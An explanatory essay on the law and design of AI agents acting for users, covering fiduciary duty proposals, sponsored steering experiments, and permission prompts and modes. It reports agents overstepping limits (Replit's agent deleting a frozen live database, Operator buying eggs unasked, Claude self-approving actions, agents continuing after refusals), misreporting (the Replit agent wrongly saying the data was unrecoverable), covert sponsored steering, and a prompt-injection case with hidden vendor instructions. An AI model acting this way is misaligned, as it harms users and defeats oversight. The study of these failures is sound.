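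Both explanations are probably true. Read-only access fits either one, because it limits theft and leaves the customer to do the tedious work of switching. JPMorgan is building Smart Cash, its own service for moving spare cash, so it evidently does not object to automation as such. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, also observes that several banks tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. It will be easier to tell the two explanations apart if outside agents can identify themselves reliably and someone agrees to cover their mistakes. A bank that still refused to let them move money to a competitor would find it hard to blame fraud. Beliūnas reports that the banks are already negotiating to sell access to outside agents.

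### How regulators and consumer groups have responded

According to Albu, regulators privately welcomed the restrictions at first, in October, though officials thought the law might need to clarify how customers authorise an AI agent to transact and who is liable when it goes wrong. The Federal Reserve declined to comment.

Banks had little official guidance to follow. Federal banking agencies had left AI agents out of their guidance all year, and in September state attorneys general urged Congress to take the opposite approach, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

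The new terms have been received less well than the blocks. By early December regulators were examining the banks' liability policies, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026). California is looking at whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who let AI agents into their accounts (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026). Unfairness is a broader question than whether a transfer was unauthorised, so a state could object to terms that make customers pay for an agent's misreading even if Regulation E does not protect them.

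Consumer groups were pressing for a wider federal law before banks wrote terms for AI agents. The National Consumer Law Center has long argued that the Electronic Fund Transfer Act should also protect people whom scammers trick into making a payment themselves. If Congress made this change and covered software acting for a customer, the victim of a hijacked agent would no longer have to prove that the thief, not the agent, had initiated the transfer. The change would not help a customer whose agent misread the instruction "compare", because no one was deceived.

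## The proposal to make providers of AI agents fiduciaries

Under the banks' new terms, a customer whose AI agent makes a costly mistake may have a claim only against the agent's provider, and usually only under a contract that the provider wrote. In August 2026, Genasci Smith, Wu and King of Stanford University proposed giving users a stronger claim. Their paper, *Designing Loyalty* (2026), argues that providers of AI agents should be fiduciaries, with a legal duty to put the user's interests before their own. Their main concern is conflicts of interest, for example when a provider has a reason to prefer one seller.

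### The $450 purchase

Riedl and Desai illustrate the problem with an AI shopping agent that can spend up to $500. The agent pays $450 for an item it could have bought for $425, because its provider has a deal with the more expensive seller.

A human legal agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty, for example by taking a commission from the seller. The agent would also have failed to disclose the $425 offer, which any buyer would want to know about. Riedl and Desai compare this to an agent who has $10,000 to buy 100 widgets, finds them for $9,000, bills the full amount and keeps the difference. The shopper's loss is harder to spot than the widget buyer's, because the reward comes from the seller.

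The commission may be much larger than the user's loss. Desai and Riedl mention an AI shopping service, Daydream, that receives a 20% commission. At that rate a $450 sale would bring in $90, while the user would be $25 worse off. A court could order a disloyal human agent to hand over the $90, which removes the reason to cheat. A provider would face the same order only if the court first decided it was the user's legal agent, and the law on that is unsettled.

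A company can create such a preference through the system prompt, standing instructions that the user normally does not see. OpenAI's February 2025 specification for its models ranked the platform's instructions first, then developers', then users'. In one of its approved examples, a shop's assistant will not sell a competitor's product and offers to describe the shop's own. That is reasonable for an assistant that represents the shop, but in one that shops for the user, the same ranking would let a hidden instruction to favour one seller override the user's interest in a low price.

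Reversing the ranking would cause other problems, since the ranking also lets a company stop users from doing things like generating defamatory posts. Loyalty therefore can't mean that the user's instructions always take priority. Agency law has a similar limit, because a legal agent is only required to obey lawful instructions.

Desai and Riedl also describe a disloyal purchase in which nobody takes a commission. An AI agent pays $350 for a phonograph, although an identical one costs $300, because the more expensive seller has promised to help end animal cruelty and the agent's training gave it similar values. A human agent who spent a client's money on a moral cause of their own would also be disloyal. Desai and Riedl want developers to train models to be loyal, as they already train them to be honest and helpful, and suggest that companies whose products pass rigorous tests might earn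 some legal protection. Training could well prevent the phonograph purchase, but it is less likely to prevent the $450 purchase, because a company that wants the commission has no reason to train its agent to refuse it.

### Whether chatbots steer users, and whether users notice

Experiments show that language models will favour a seller when a company asks them to. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues, 2026) summarises a test in which Wu and colleagues gave 23 models system prompts encouraging sponsored products. Most recommended a sponsored product over a cheaper equivalent, in one case a flight that cost about twice as much. The models also concealed the sponsorship, and promoted payday loans when instructed to in the system prompt. They left out options or framed them unevenly, but seldom lied outright.

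*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on 12 models, with 100 trials of each experiment per model, and came close to the original's central estimate. Of the ways it tested for users to counter the steering, a short prompt worked best. The prompt made sponsored recommendations 47 times rarer on average in ten open-source models and eliminated them in two OpenAI models, but a user has to suspect a problem before trying it.

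In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose one book from a real Kindle catalogue to receive after the study. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models. Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether the system had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, or zero if the participant had noticed no favouritism.

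| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

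Position on the page made little difference, but persuasion nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The labels and warning reduced that share by less than six percentage points, which could be due to chance. The chatbot was less persuasive when it hid its aim, but it still led far more people to choose sponsored books than the search page did. Among participants whom the chatbot tried to persuade without labels or concealment, only 22.3% noticed any favouritism. Those who noticed were usually right about which books it had promoted. The score for the labelled version may understate what people saw, because some may not have counted openly labelled promotion as bias.

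The experiment found little evidence that participants ended up with worse books. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these were no worse on average than the others. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups and hardly at all among those who had used the search page.

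A legal agent can breach the duty of loyalty without causing a loss, so the lack of measured harm would not excuse a disloyal agent. That lack matters more to a legislator deciding whether a new duty is worth the burden it imposes. Wu and colleagues tested sponsored products that were clearly worse value, but on models, while Salvi and colleagues tested human buyers with sponsored products that were just as good. The $450 purchase combines a real buyer with a worse deal. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) cautions that a model's choice of product does not measure what a person gains or loses. The paper examines how an assistant can steer shoppers more subtly through the questions it asks, but it uses only synthetic shoppers.

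All these experiments set up the models to promote something, so they do not show how often companies do this. Salvi's chatbots also only gave advice, and participants could look at other books before choosing. A user whose AI agent completes the purchase may never see the alternatives, which probably makes favouritism even harder to notice.

### What the Stanford brief proposes

Genasci Smith and colleagues would place the duty on developers, which train the model that powers an AI agent, and on deployers, which offer the agent to users. These companies, not the software itself, would owe the duty to the user, but only while an agent under their control acts with authority the user has delegated, and only within the scope of that delegation.

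This limit follows the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which governs American workplace pensions. The act makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions, so a company can owe strict duties for one task and none for another. The proposed duty would initially cover healthcare and finance, where many professionals and firms are already fiduciaries.

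It would include at least four obligations:

- **Disclosure:** tell users about referral fees, revenue sharing and other commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions.
- **No harmful steering:** keep the agent from directing users to the company's own products or partners in ways that "materially undermine" users' interests.
- **Limits on data:** use what the agent learns only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use.
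- **Consent to serious actions:** get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions, or before acting in sensitive fields such as finance.

Genasci Smith and colleagues do not think disclosure alone is enough. Disclosure helps only people who have the time and skill to judge what they read, and an alternative if they dislike it. An AI agent may also accept a website's terms without showing them to the user. The results for "Sponsored" labels support this view, since more than half of the participants who saw the labels still chose a sponsored book.

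The brief's main example of a conflict is Amazon's "Buy for Me", an AI agent that has bought products from other companies' websites for Amazon customers since April 2025. Amazon made it part of a broader assistant, Alexa for Shopping, in May 2026. The assistant gives customers more choice, but Amazon gains from keeping them in its app, collecting data on what they buy elsewhere and steering them toward its advertisers. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that Amazon does not tell customers how the assistant weighs Amazon's products against others, though they do not show that Amazon steers customers toward its advertisers.

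#### What the duty would leave out

The proposal would not cover the $450 purchase at first, because it is neither healthcare nor finance. If Congress later extended the duty to shopping, the company would clearly have breached it by not disclosing its deal. The company would also have steered the user unlawfully if a $25 difference counted as "materially" undermining the user's interests. The Restatement of Agency is stricter on this point. Its test is whether the agent received a material benefit, so a $90 commission would be a breach.

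The proposed duty covers only delegated authority, which also leaves a gap when an AI agent exceeds that authority. Fowler asked Operator to find eggs, and it bought them. Read literally, the proposal would have required OpenAI to be loyal in the search but not in the purchase, because Fowler had delegated only the search. The consent requirement for high-stakes actions probably wouldn't cover a $31 grocery order either. Under agency law, exceeding one's authority is itself a breach of duty, and a statute could include that rule.

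A system that only gives advice may fall outside the proposal. Salvi's chatbots changed many people's choices but did not buy anything, so they probably did not act with delegated authority. A company could avoid the duty by having its assistant recommend the $450 offer and leave the user to make the purchase.

#### Standards bodies, regulators and Congress

Genasci Smith and colleagues expect private lawsuits to do little to enforce fiduciary duties, because users cannot see most breaches and lose only a small sum from each. They therefore propose dividing enforcement among several public bodies.

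Under the proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which began an initiative on AI agent standards in February 2026, would develop digital identifiers with industry groups. An AI agent that uses a customer's login now looks like the customer. With an identifier, a bank or shop could check who the user is, which company runs the agent and what the user has authorised. The credentials would be short-lived, limited to one task and easy to revoke. An identifier would not necessarily have stopped Operator from buying Fowler's eggs, because someone or something must first turn "find the cheapest eggs" into a list of permitted actions. If Operator had misread the request then, its credential would have included permission to buy.

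The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Its AI cases have mostly concerned exaggerated claims about products, but Genasci Smith and colleagues suggest that it could treat hidden favouritism as unfair. Its guidelines on endorsements also call for disclosure of connections that might affect a recommendation's credibility, though nobody yet knows how the FTC will apply them to AI agents. Under the proposal, companies would have to report serious incidents to the FTC, such as unauthorised actions or financial damage.

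Congress would have the largest role. It would create the fiduciary duty, require the incident reports and pass a general privacy law. That law would limit AI agents to the data they need for a task and regulate how they pass data between services. The researchers think a statute is necessary because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly, so courts are unlikely to impose the duty on their own. Stern and Greenwood, by contrast, think a provider may already be its customer's legal agent.

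In June 2026, Senator Mark Warner circulated a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act. Providers would register with the FTC, and their agents could not benefit the provider "to the detriment of the user". The draft also directs NIST to write standards for identifying AI agents, but does not require companies to adopt them. Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to make compliance with those standards a condition of registration.

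### Robo-advisers

American law already imposes fiduciary duties on companies that advise people through software. A robo-adviser is an online service that asks customers about their finances and goals, then uses an algorithm to select investments. The firm that runs it generally registers under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 and owes clients the same duties of care and loyalty as a firm of human advisers. Because the firm owes these duties, nobody has had to decide whether the algorithm is a fiduciary.

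Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, published guidance for robo-advisers in February 2017. It called on firms to explain what the algorithm did, what it assumed and how much humans were involved. Firms also had to collect enough information to give suitable advice, and the guidance suggested ways to handle contradictory answers, such as alerting the client. It also covered internal controls, including testing and monitoring the algorithm. The guidance predates AI agents built on language models, but a check for contradictory answers would also be useful in software that has to work out whether a user wants it to find something or buy it.

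These duties have not prevented every conflict of interest. In 2022 three Charles Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges over a robo-adviser that they advertised as having no advisory or hidden fees. The service kept part of each client's portfolio in cash, which Schwab's affiliated bank lent out at a profit. According to the SEC, Schwab did not tell clients that its own data showed the cash would reduce their returns under most market conditions. The companies neither admitted nor denied the findings. The cash holdings worked much like the deal in the $450 purchase, because the client received a working product and could not see why the software had made that choice, but in Schwab's case there was a legal duty that a regulator could enforce.

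#### Recommending trades and making them

Some investment advisers only recommend trades, and the client approves each one. Others have discretion to trade without asking, within goals the client sets. The Advisers Act makes both kinds fiduciaries, so an adviser that recommends a fund must disclose any commission it earns on the fund, even though the client makes the final choice. In practice, the duty requires more of an adviser with discretion, which must keep watching the account, stay within the client's objectives and, if it selects the brokers, seek the best terms for each trade. An adviser that only recommends may have agreed to give advice once, with no continuing duty to monitor the account.

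The difference is greater for stockbrokers. In *Leib v. Merrill Lynch* (1978), a federal court in Michigan held that a broker without discretion owes duties trade by trade. The broker must study an investment before recommending it, explain its risks, disclose any personal interest in it and trade only with the customer's permission. A broker with discretion must also follow the market, protect the customer's interests as conditions change and report each completed trade. Today, brokers who make recommendations to retail customers must comply with the SEC's Regulation Best Interest. The SEC generally treats a broker with continuing discretion over an account as an investment adviser.

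Investment law therefore covers both advisors and agents. It applies the duty of loyalty to recommendations and adds further duties when the client gives up the final decision. The Stanford proposal applies only once the user delegates. If it copied investment law, a shopping assistant that recommended the $450 offer would also have to disclose its deal, and a company could not avoid the duty by having the user make the final click.

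#### Examinations

SEC examiners inspect advisers' records without waiting for a client to complain, so they can find breaches that clients cannot see. For fiscal year 2026, they planned to check how advisers identified, disclosed and reduced conflicts of interest, according to the law firm Groom. Another law firm, Dorsey (2025), reports that examiners would check whether firms described their automated investment tools and AI accurately, whether internal controls matched those descriptions, and whether the advice met the firms' legal obligations.

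Almazora (2026), in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, reports that the SEC's exam priorities again include advisers' fee conflicts, along with complex products and "super intelligence" threats. Hunter (2026), in *Six Takeaways From the SEC’s 2027 Exam Priorities*, explains that "super intelligence" is the term a September executive order directs federal agencies to use for AI. Providers of shopping assistants face no comparable examinations. If Congress made them fiduciaries without giving a regulator access to their records, it would impose the duty that advisers have without the means of discovering breaches.

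### Objections from agency law

Kolt uses agency law to identify what can go wrong with AI agents, but doubts that its usual remedies will work on them. One problem is information asymmetry, because a user cannot easily judge an AI agent's abilities before using it and may not be able to tell afterwards whether it did the job well. Another is discretion. In Kolt's example, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, without saying which platform to use, what to sell or how to market it. A third is loyalty, because the user may not know that a conflict of interest exists and could not write instructions to cover every possible one.

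A fiduciary duty would help with discretion and loyalty, because it fills gaps in the instructions with a general requirement to act in the user's interests. Kolt sees a need for such a duty but warns that it would be hard to translate for software. Kolt also questions whether the usual ways of making agents comply would have any effect:

- **Incentives:** profit sharing and penalties work on people who want money. A program has no such motive unless someone gives it one, which would create the conflict of interest the law is trying to prevent.
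- **Monitoring:** AI agents can act too quickly and in too many places for people to check. Other AI systems could watch them, but might fail in the same ways.
- **Enforcement:** fines, prison and loss of reputation do not deter software.

Cheong and colleagues go further and conclude that AI agents are not ready to be legal agents. They object that the relationship involves too many parties, that the software cannot perform a legal agent's duties, and that liability cannot deter it. The Stanford proposal does not make the software a legal agent, so each objection needs to be considered separately.

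#### Liability cannot deter software

Placing the duty on companies answers this objection almost completely. A company has money and a reputation to lose, and can change the software in response to a judgment. Kolt also favours placing liability on whichever companies or users are best able to prevent the harm and pay for it. The same answer applies to incentives, since taking away a $90 commission would matter to the company but not to the program.

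A fiduciary duty is a weaker answer when the problem is incompetence. Kolt observes that human agents often cause harm through disloyalty, while AI agents often cause it because they cannot do the task. Cheong and colleagues cite an AI agent that reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. Nobody profited, so a duty of loyalty would not help. The server's owner would have to rely on the duty of care, but Cheong and colleagues point out that AI agents have no professional standard of competence and that scores on performance tests do not provide one. The Stanford brief contains little about the duty of care.

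#### The software cannot perform the duties

Whether this objection holds depends on the duty. The company can meet much of the duty of loyalty by refusing commissions or keeping sellers' preferences out of the system prompt, without having to make the program feel loyal.

An AI agent can also serve the wrong person without its provider choosing that. Cheong and colleagues describe agents that disclosed 124 emails, some containing bank details and medical records, after someone other than the owner said the request was urgent. A human agent who did this might have been bribed, but the software did it because it could not reliably tell its user from a stranger. A duty could require the provider to take reasonable security measures, but current techniques cannot guarantee that an AI agent will resist every such trick.

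Similarly, some things are easier for a company to disclose than others. It knows which sellers pay it and can tell users, but it may be unable to explain why its AI agent chose $450 on a particular day, because a model's stated reasons do not reliably reflect how it reached its answer. Cheong and colleagues also mention an AI agent that told a researcher it had deleted certain names that were still in its working memory. In such cases, an independent record of what the software did is more useful than the software's own account.

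#### The relationship has too many parties

Agency law assumes one principal and one legal agent. Cheong and colleagues argue that at least four parties shape an AI agent's behaviour: the company that trains the model, the company that hosts it, the developer that builds the product and the user. The user may have a contract with only one of the companies and cannot see what the others have done. None of these companies alone fits the role of legal agent.

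Naming developers and deployers as fiduciaries gives the user someone to sue, but does not settle which of them is responsible for a particular breach. The pension act's approach partly solves this by tying the duty to what each company does. If the company behind a shopping app wrote the instruction to favour a seller and took the commission, it would be responsible for the $450 purchase, and the company that trained the model would not. Responsibility for the phonograph purchase is harder to assign because the preference came from training. The app's company may not have known about it, and the company that trained the model may never have considered shopping.

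Cheong and colleagues suggest making companies liable for certain harms without proof of fault, or requiring a company that controls the evidence to prove it did nothing wrong. Kolt mentions a related idea, a presumption of disloyalty unless the agent's actions could be justified as serving the user. Any of these rules would help a user whose only evidence is a $450 receipt.

Such rules need records, and Cheong and colleagues want systems to log each time a provider's rules or commercial interests override the user's goal. If the log also listed the offers the agent had found, an examiner could see the $425 price. This would partly solve Kolt's monitoring problem, since examiners could check a sample of purchases afterwards instead of watching each one.

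The two positions are closer than the title *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* suggests. Cheong and colleagues cite the Investment Advisers Act as a model for dividing duties among several firms. They differ from Genasci Smith and colleagues mainly in what they want now, which is for companies to tell users plainly that an AI agent is not a fiduciary and owes them no loyalty, just as financial advisers disclose whether they are fiduciaries or brokers. Disclosure would correct a false belief, but the user would still pay $450.

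#### Specialised products and users with opposing interests

Kolt raises another difficulty, which affects the plan to start with finance and healthcare. If the law set stricter requirements for AI agents built for a particular field, large companies such as OpenAI and Google might stop building them and leave the work to smaller firms with fewer resources to make them safe. Basing the duty on what the software does would reduce this risk, because the provider of a general-purpose assistant that moved a customer's savings would owe the same duty of loyalty as the provider of a specialised banking agent.

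One company may also serve users whose interests conflict. Kolt gives the example of a buyer and a seller who negotiate through AI agents from the same provider. A human agent may act for both sides only if both consent, and a provider with millions of users could not realistically obtain meaningful consent for every negotiation. A statute would have to define loyalty in such cases, perhaps by requiring the provider to keep the two users' information separate and to give neither side an advantage.

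### Users and shareholders

The idea of making technology companies fiduciaries predates AI agents. In 2015 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that hold large amounts of personal data as "information fiduciaries". These companies would owe users duties similar to those of a financial adviser who handles a client's money.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that the directors of a company such as Facebook already owe duties to its shareholders, who profit when the company uses people's data and attention to sell advertising. Loyalty to users would often require the company to give up that profit. They wrote, in a line that Kolt quotes, that a fiduciary with such opposed loyalties "teeters on the edge of contradiction".

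Genasci Smith and colleagues answer that companies in finance and healthcare already manage duties to clients and patients alongside duties to shareholders, and that the duties to clients and patients sometimes take priority. This is a good answer to the legal part of the objection. Directors may pursue profit only within the law, so a statute requiring loyalty to users would restrict how the company earned its money, much as safety laws do.

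A fiduciary duty also suits AI agents better than it suits social media. Cheong and colleagues observe that a platform serves many users whose interests conflict and who seldom give it a specific task. Someone who tells an AI agent to buy a phonograph has given it one job, and a court can ask whether the provider put its own interests first in doing that job. The Stanford proposal covers only such tasks, so it avoids much of the difficulty of deciding what loyalty to every Facebook user would mean.

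The economic part of Khan and Pozen's objection is harder to answer. Patients and investors usually pay for advice, directly or through an insurer, but a company that gives its AI agent away must earn money from someone else, most obviously sellers. Schwab charged no advisory fee for its robo-adviser and earned money from clients' cash while it was their fiduciary. A duty of loyalty would give regulators grounds to act if the provider of a free shopping agent did something similar, but the provider would still have an incentive to do it.

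## Permission prompts and modes: showing users which role the system is in

An AI agent can take actions its user thought it couldn't, even if its provider is perfectly loyal. Designers try to prevent this by showing the user what the agent is about to do, making it ask first, or removing its ability to act. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, tried to get the same protection by telling an AI agent not to change anything.

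### The frozen database

Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, whose service builds software from plain-language requests. The agent deleted his live database during a "code and action freeze" he had declared, Fortune (2025) reports. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). SFist (2025) quotes a further instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

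These instructions describe an advisor, but they changed only the model's input. The agent could still write to the database, and evidently nothing outside the model stopped a command that broke the freeze. Tessl, a maker of AI coding tools, explains that Replit apps at the time used a single database for both development and live customer data. An agent that could change test data could therefore change customer data.

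The agent then misled Lemkin about the damage by telling him that nobody could recover the data. He seems to have believed this, although The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature. Replit did restore the database. The agent also described a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and said that it had "panicked", but the word "panicked" explains little because a model's account of its own actions is unreliable.

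Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the failure "unacceptable" and that the company gave new apps separate development and live databases. Changes now go to the development database first, and a developer must move them to the live one. Replit's documentation also describes warnings about changes that could remove data and a way to test an update on a copy of the live database.

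Masad also promised a mode limited to planning and chat. Replit later released it as "plan mode", which Sawers (2025) describes as keeping the assistant "in the role of advisor rather than operator". The ordinary setting became "Build mode", according to the company announcement that PulseAugur reproduces.

### Mode error

A mode error happens when someone acts as if a machine were in one mode while it is in another, such as typing a password without noticing that caps lock is on. The best-known examples come from aviation. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. The pilots set the descent with a knob that controlled an angle in one mode and a speed in another. Investigators could not prove the cause, but the usual explanation is that the pilots wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in the other mode, where "33" meant 3,300 feet per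 minute. Airbus later changed the display so that the two settings looked different.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied cockpit automation in the 1990s, found that pilots were especially likely to lose track of the automation's mode when it changed without a direct command. AI agents often change roles this way. A cockpit at least has a fixed set of modes and displays the current one, but a chat window takes questions and orders through the same text box. Fowler didn't press anything to mark the change when Operator went from searching for eggs to buying them.

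Lemkin's mistake was slightly different. The pilots near Strasbourg would have been wrong about which of two modes the autopilot was in. Lemkin thought his instruction to freeze had put the software into a second mode, but the software had only one, so a clearer display could not have helped him.

Chromium's *You Probably Don’t Need a Permission Prompt* quotes a principle from the security researcher Ka-Ping Yee that covers both mistakes. Under this principle, a system is secure for a user if what it can do stays within what the user believes it can do. A designer can meet this standard by correcting the user's belief or by limiting the software.

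### Ask, plan and act

Many coding agents now have separate modes for answering questions, drafting a plan, and editing files and running commands. The names vary, but common ones are "ask", "plan", and "act" or "build". Users deliberately change the agent's role by switching modes. Designers combine modes with previews, approval prompts and logs. The egg purchase shows how each might have worked.

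| Design | What it would have done for Fowler | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate modes | Operator could not order until he switched it out of search mode | The user forgets which mode is on |
| Preview | He would have seen the basket and the $31.43 total | The preview may be wrong, as Operator's $19.68 total was |
| Approval prompt | Operator would have waited for a yes before paying | The software skips the question, or the user agrees without reading |
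| Action log | He would have found the purchase in a list of steps | The record comes after the money has gone |

Each of these can be a label or a restriction. A plan mode is a restriction if the software around the model prevents it from changing files, whatever it generates. If the mode only adds "do not change anything" to the model's instructions, the model can still make changes, as it could under Lemkin's freeze. The button that turns on the mode could look identical in both cases. Operator's model was only trained to ask for confirmation, so it could skip that step.

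*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives another example of an instruction that failed to restrict an agent. A safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

Even a real restriction covers only part of what an agent can do. Slides from the computer science department at UT Austin separate three layers of control. Permission rules in the agent's software determine when it pauses. The operating system limits what a running program can see and use. The application can check which outside effects to allow. If an agent writes a program that submits students' grades to a university system, no permission rule applies when that program runs. The operating system cannot detect a wrong grade, so only a check in the application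 could catch one.

#### When the label and the restriction differ

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested the permission settings of five commercial AI agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each tool. Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes approved an action itself. For example, it created an email draft without asking, and the browser's record of the request listed approval as not required. When asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from the user's prompt. A draft is easy to delete, but users could not turn this behaviour off without blocking the tool completely.

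Other systems had similar gaps. Users of Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, could not revoke its access to a folder. New sessions started without that access, but reopened sessions kept it. In ordinary chat, ChatGPT asked for approval of every action covered by a permission setting. Its agent mode, however, worked in a remote browser for which users could not set permissions, and it opened Gmail there freely. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, did better on this point because it had a visible setting for automatic review, off by default, but that setting applied to every tool at once.

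Michael and Roesner could not see inside the products, and companies may have closed these gaps since. Their review of 21 proposed permission systems suggests that the problem is also hard in principle. None of the 21 met all three of their criteria: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that does not rely on an AI model's judgement. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. The commercial products mostly left users to choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer they could barely inspect or control.

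### How programmers answer permission prompts

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners who see many such prompts how they respond. They interviewed 18 between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers. Just under half said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so respondents probably paid less attention than they reported. One interviewee said that reading everything defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

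Salerno and colleagues also cite an Anthropic figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of these requests may be harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. But someone who approves nearly every request has little reason to expect the next one to be different.

Programmers are most wary at roughly the point where an advisor becomes an agent. Nearly all of the 107 programmers were more willing to grant read permission than other kinds, and 77% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. The students who used OpenClaw similarly wanted to approve emails but not file searches.

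A permission can also be much wider than the task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The agent stayed within its permissions but exceeded the scope of delegation. Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued in some other way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. A single "Deny" button does not distinguish "do not run this command" from "do not attempt this at all".

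More than half of the respondents wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done. Such a record would help in a dispute, and would have given Lemkin better evidence than the agent's own account. It is less likely to prevent mistakes, since 42% said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of an agent's reasoning because they are short of time, tired or given too much information.

### Three approval schemes

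People who tire of prompts might do better by setting rules in advance. Yan tested this on 113 people without a professional software background, who supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond them.

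One group approved or refused each action. In another group, an AI reviewer approved eight necessary actions and referred the other ten to the participant. The last group first set four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Scheme | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when the participant was asked |
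|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| AI reviewer | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Participant's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Of the 791 overreaching actions across the three groups, 386 went ahead. Participants explicitly approved 371 of them, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

The rules gave little protection because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left those decisions to a prompt. Even for private information, 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". Choosing "never" would have blocked no useful action that day, but they could not have known this when they wrote the rules, so "ask" was a reasonable choice.

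The reason they then approved so much is less clear. Participants who chose "never" saw no prompts in that category, so the approval figure excludes the people most likely to refuse. That cannot explain the whole difference, because the rule-writers also blocked less overreach when Yan counted automatic blocks. People who have written rules may assume that any prompt they still see has already passed a filter, but the experiment did not test this. The gap between the rule-writers and the group that approved everything was statistically reliable, but the gap between the rule-writers and the AI reviewer's group was not after correction for multiple comparisons.

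"Overreach" here means an action outside the assigned task, and users would not always object to one. Between 84% and 100% of those asked approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, and many real travellers would welcome one. The experiment also involved no real money or messages. Still, it shows that an approval prompt does little to stop an agent that keeps proposing slightly more than the user wanted. Participants in all three groups reported feeling about equally in control, and highly so, which means they were poor judges of how well each scheme protected them.

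Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated approvals. If a user keeps approving messages to one person, the system could offer a rule that allows messages to that person. Salerno and colleagues warn against reading repeated approvals as a preference, because they may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Having the user confirm the new rule, as Yan proposes, helps, but a tired user can approve that prompt too. The same difficulty arises in agency law when a principal repeatedly lets a legal agent overstep, though a human agent can at least notice that the principal is distracted.

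### What an approval prompt shows

A careful user can still approve the wrong action if the permission prompt leaves out relevant information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the file name looks ordinary. The user can't tell that sending the file breaks the instruction without knowing how the agent made it.

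Hossain and colleagues tested four prompts on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each design. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
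| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last design showed users a consequence statement, just above the buttons, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Users had to judge whether the original instruction allowed this. The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information in the first place.

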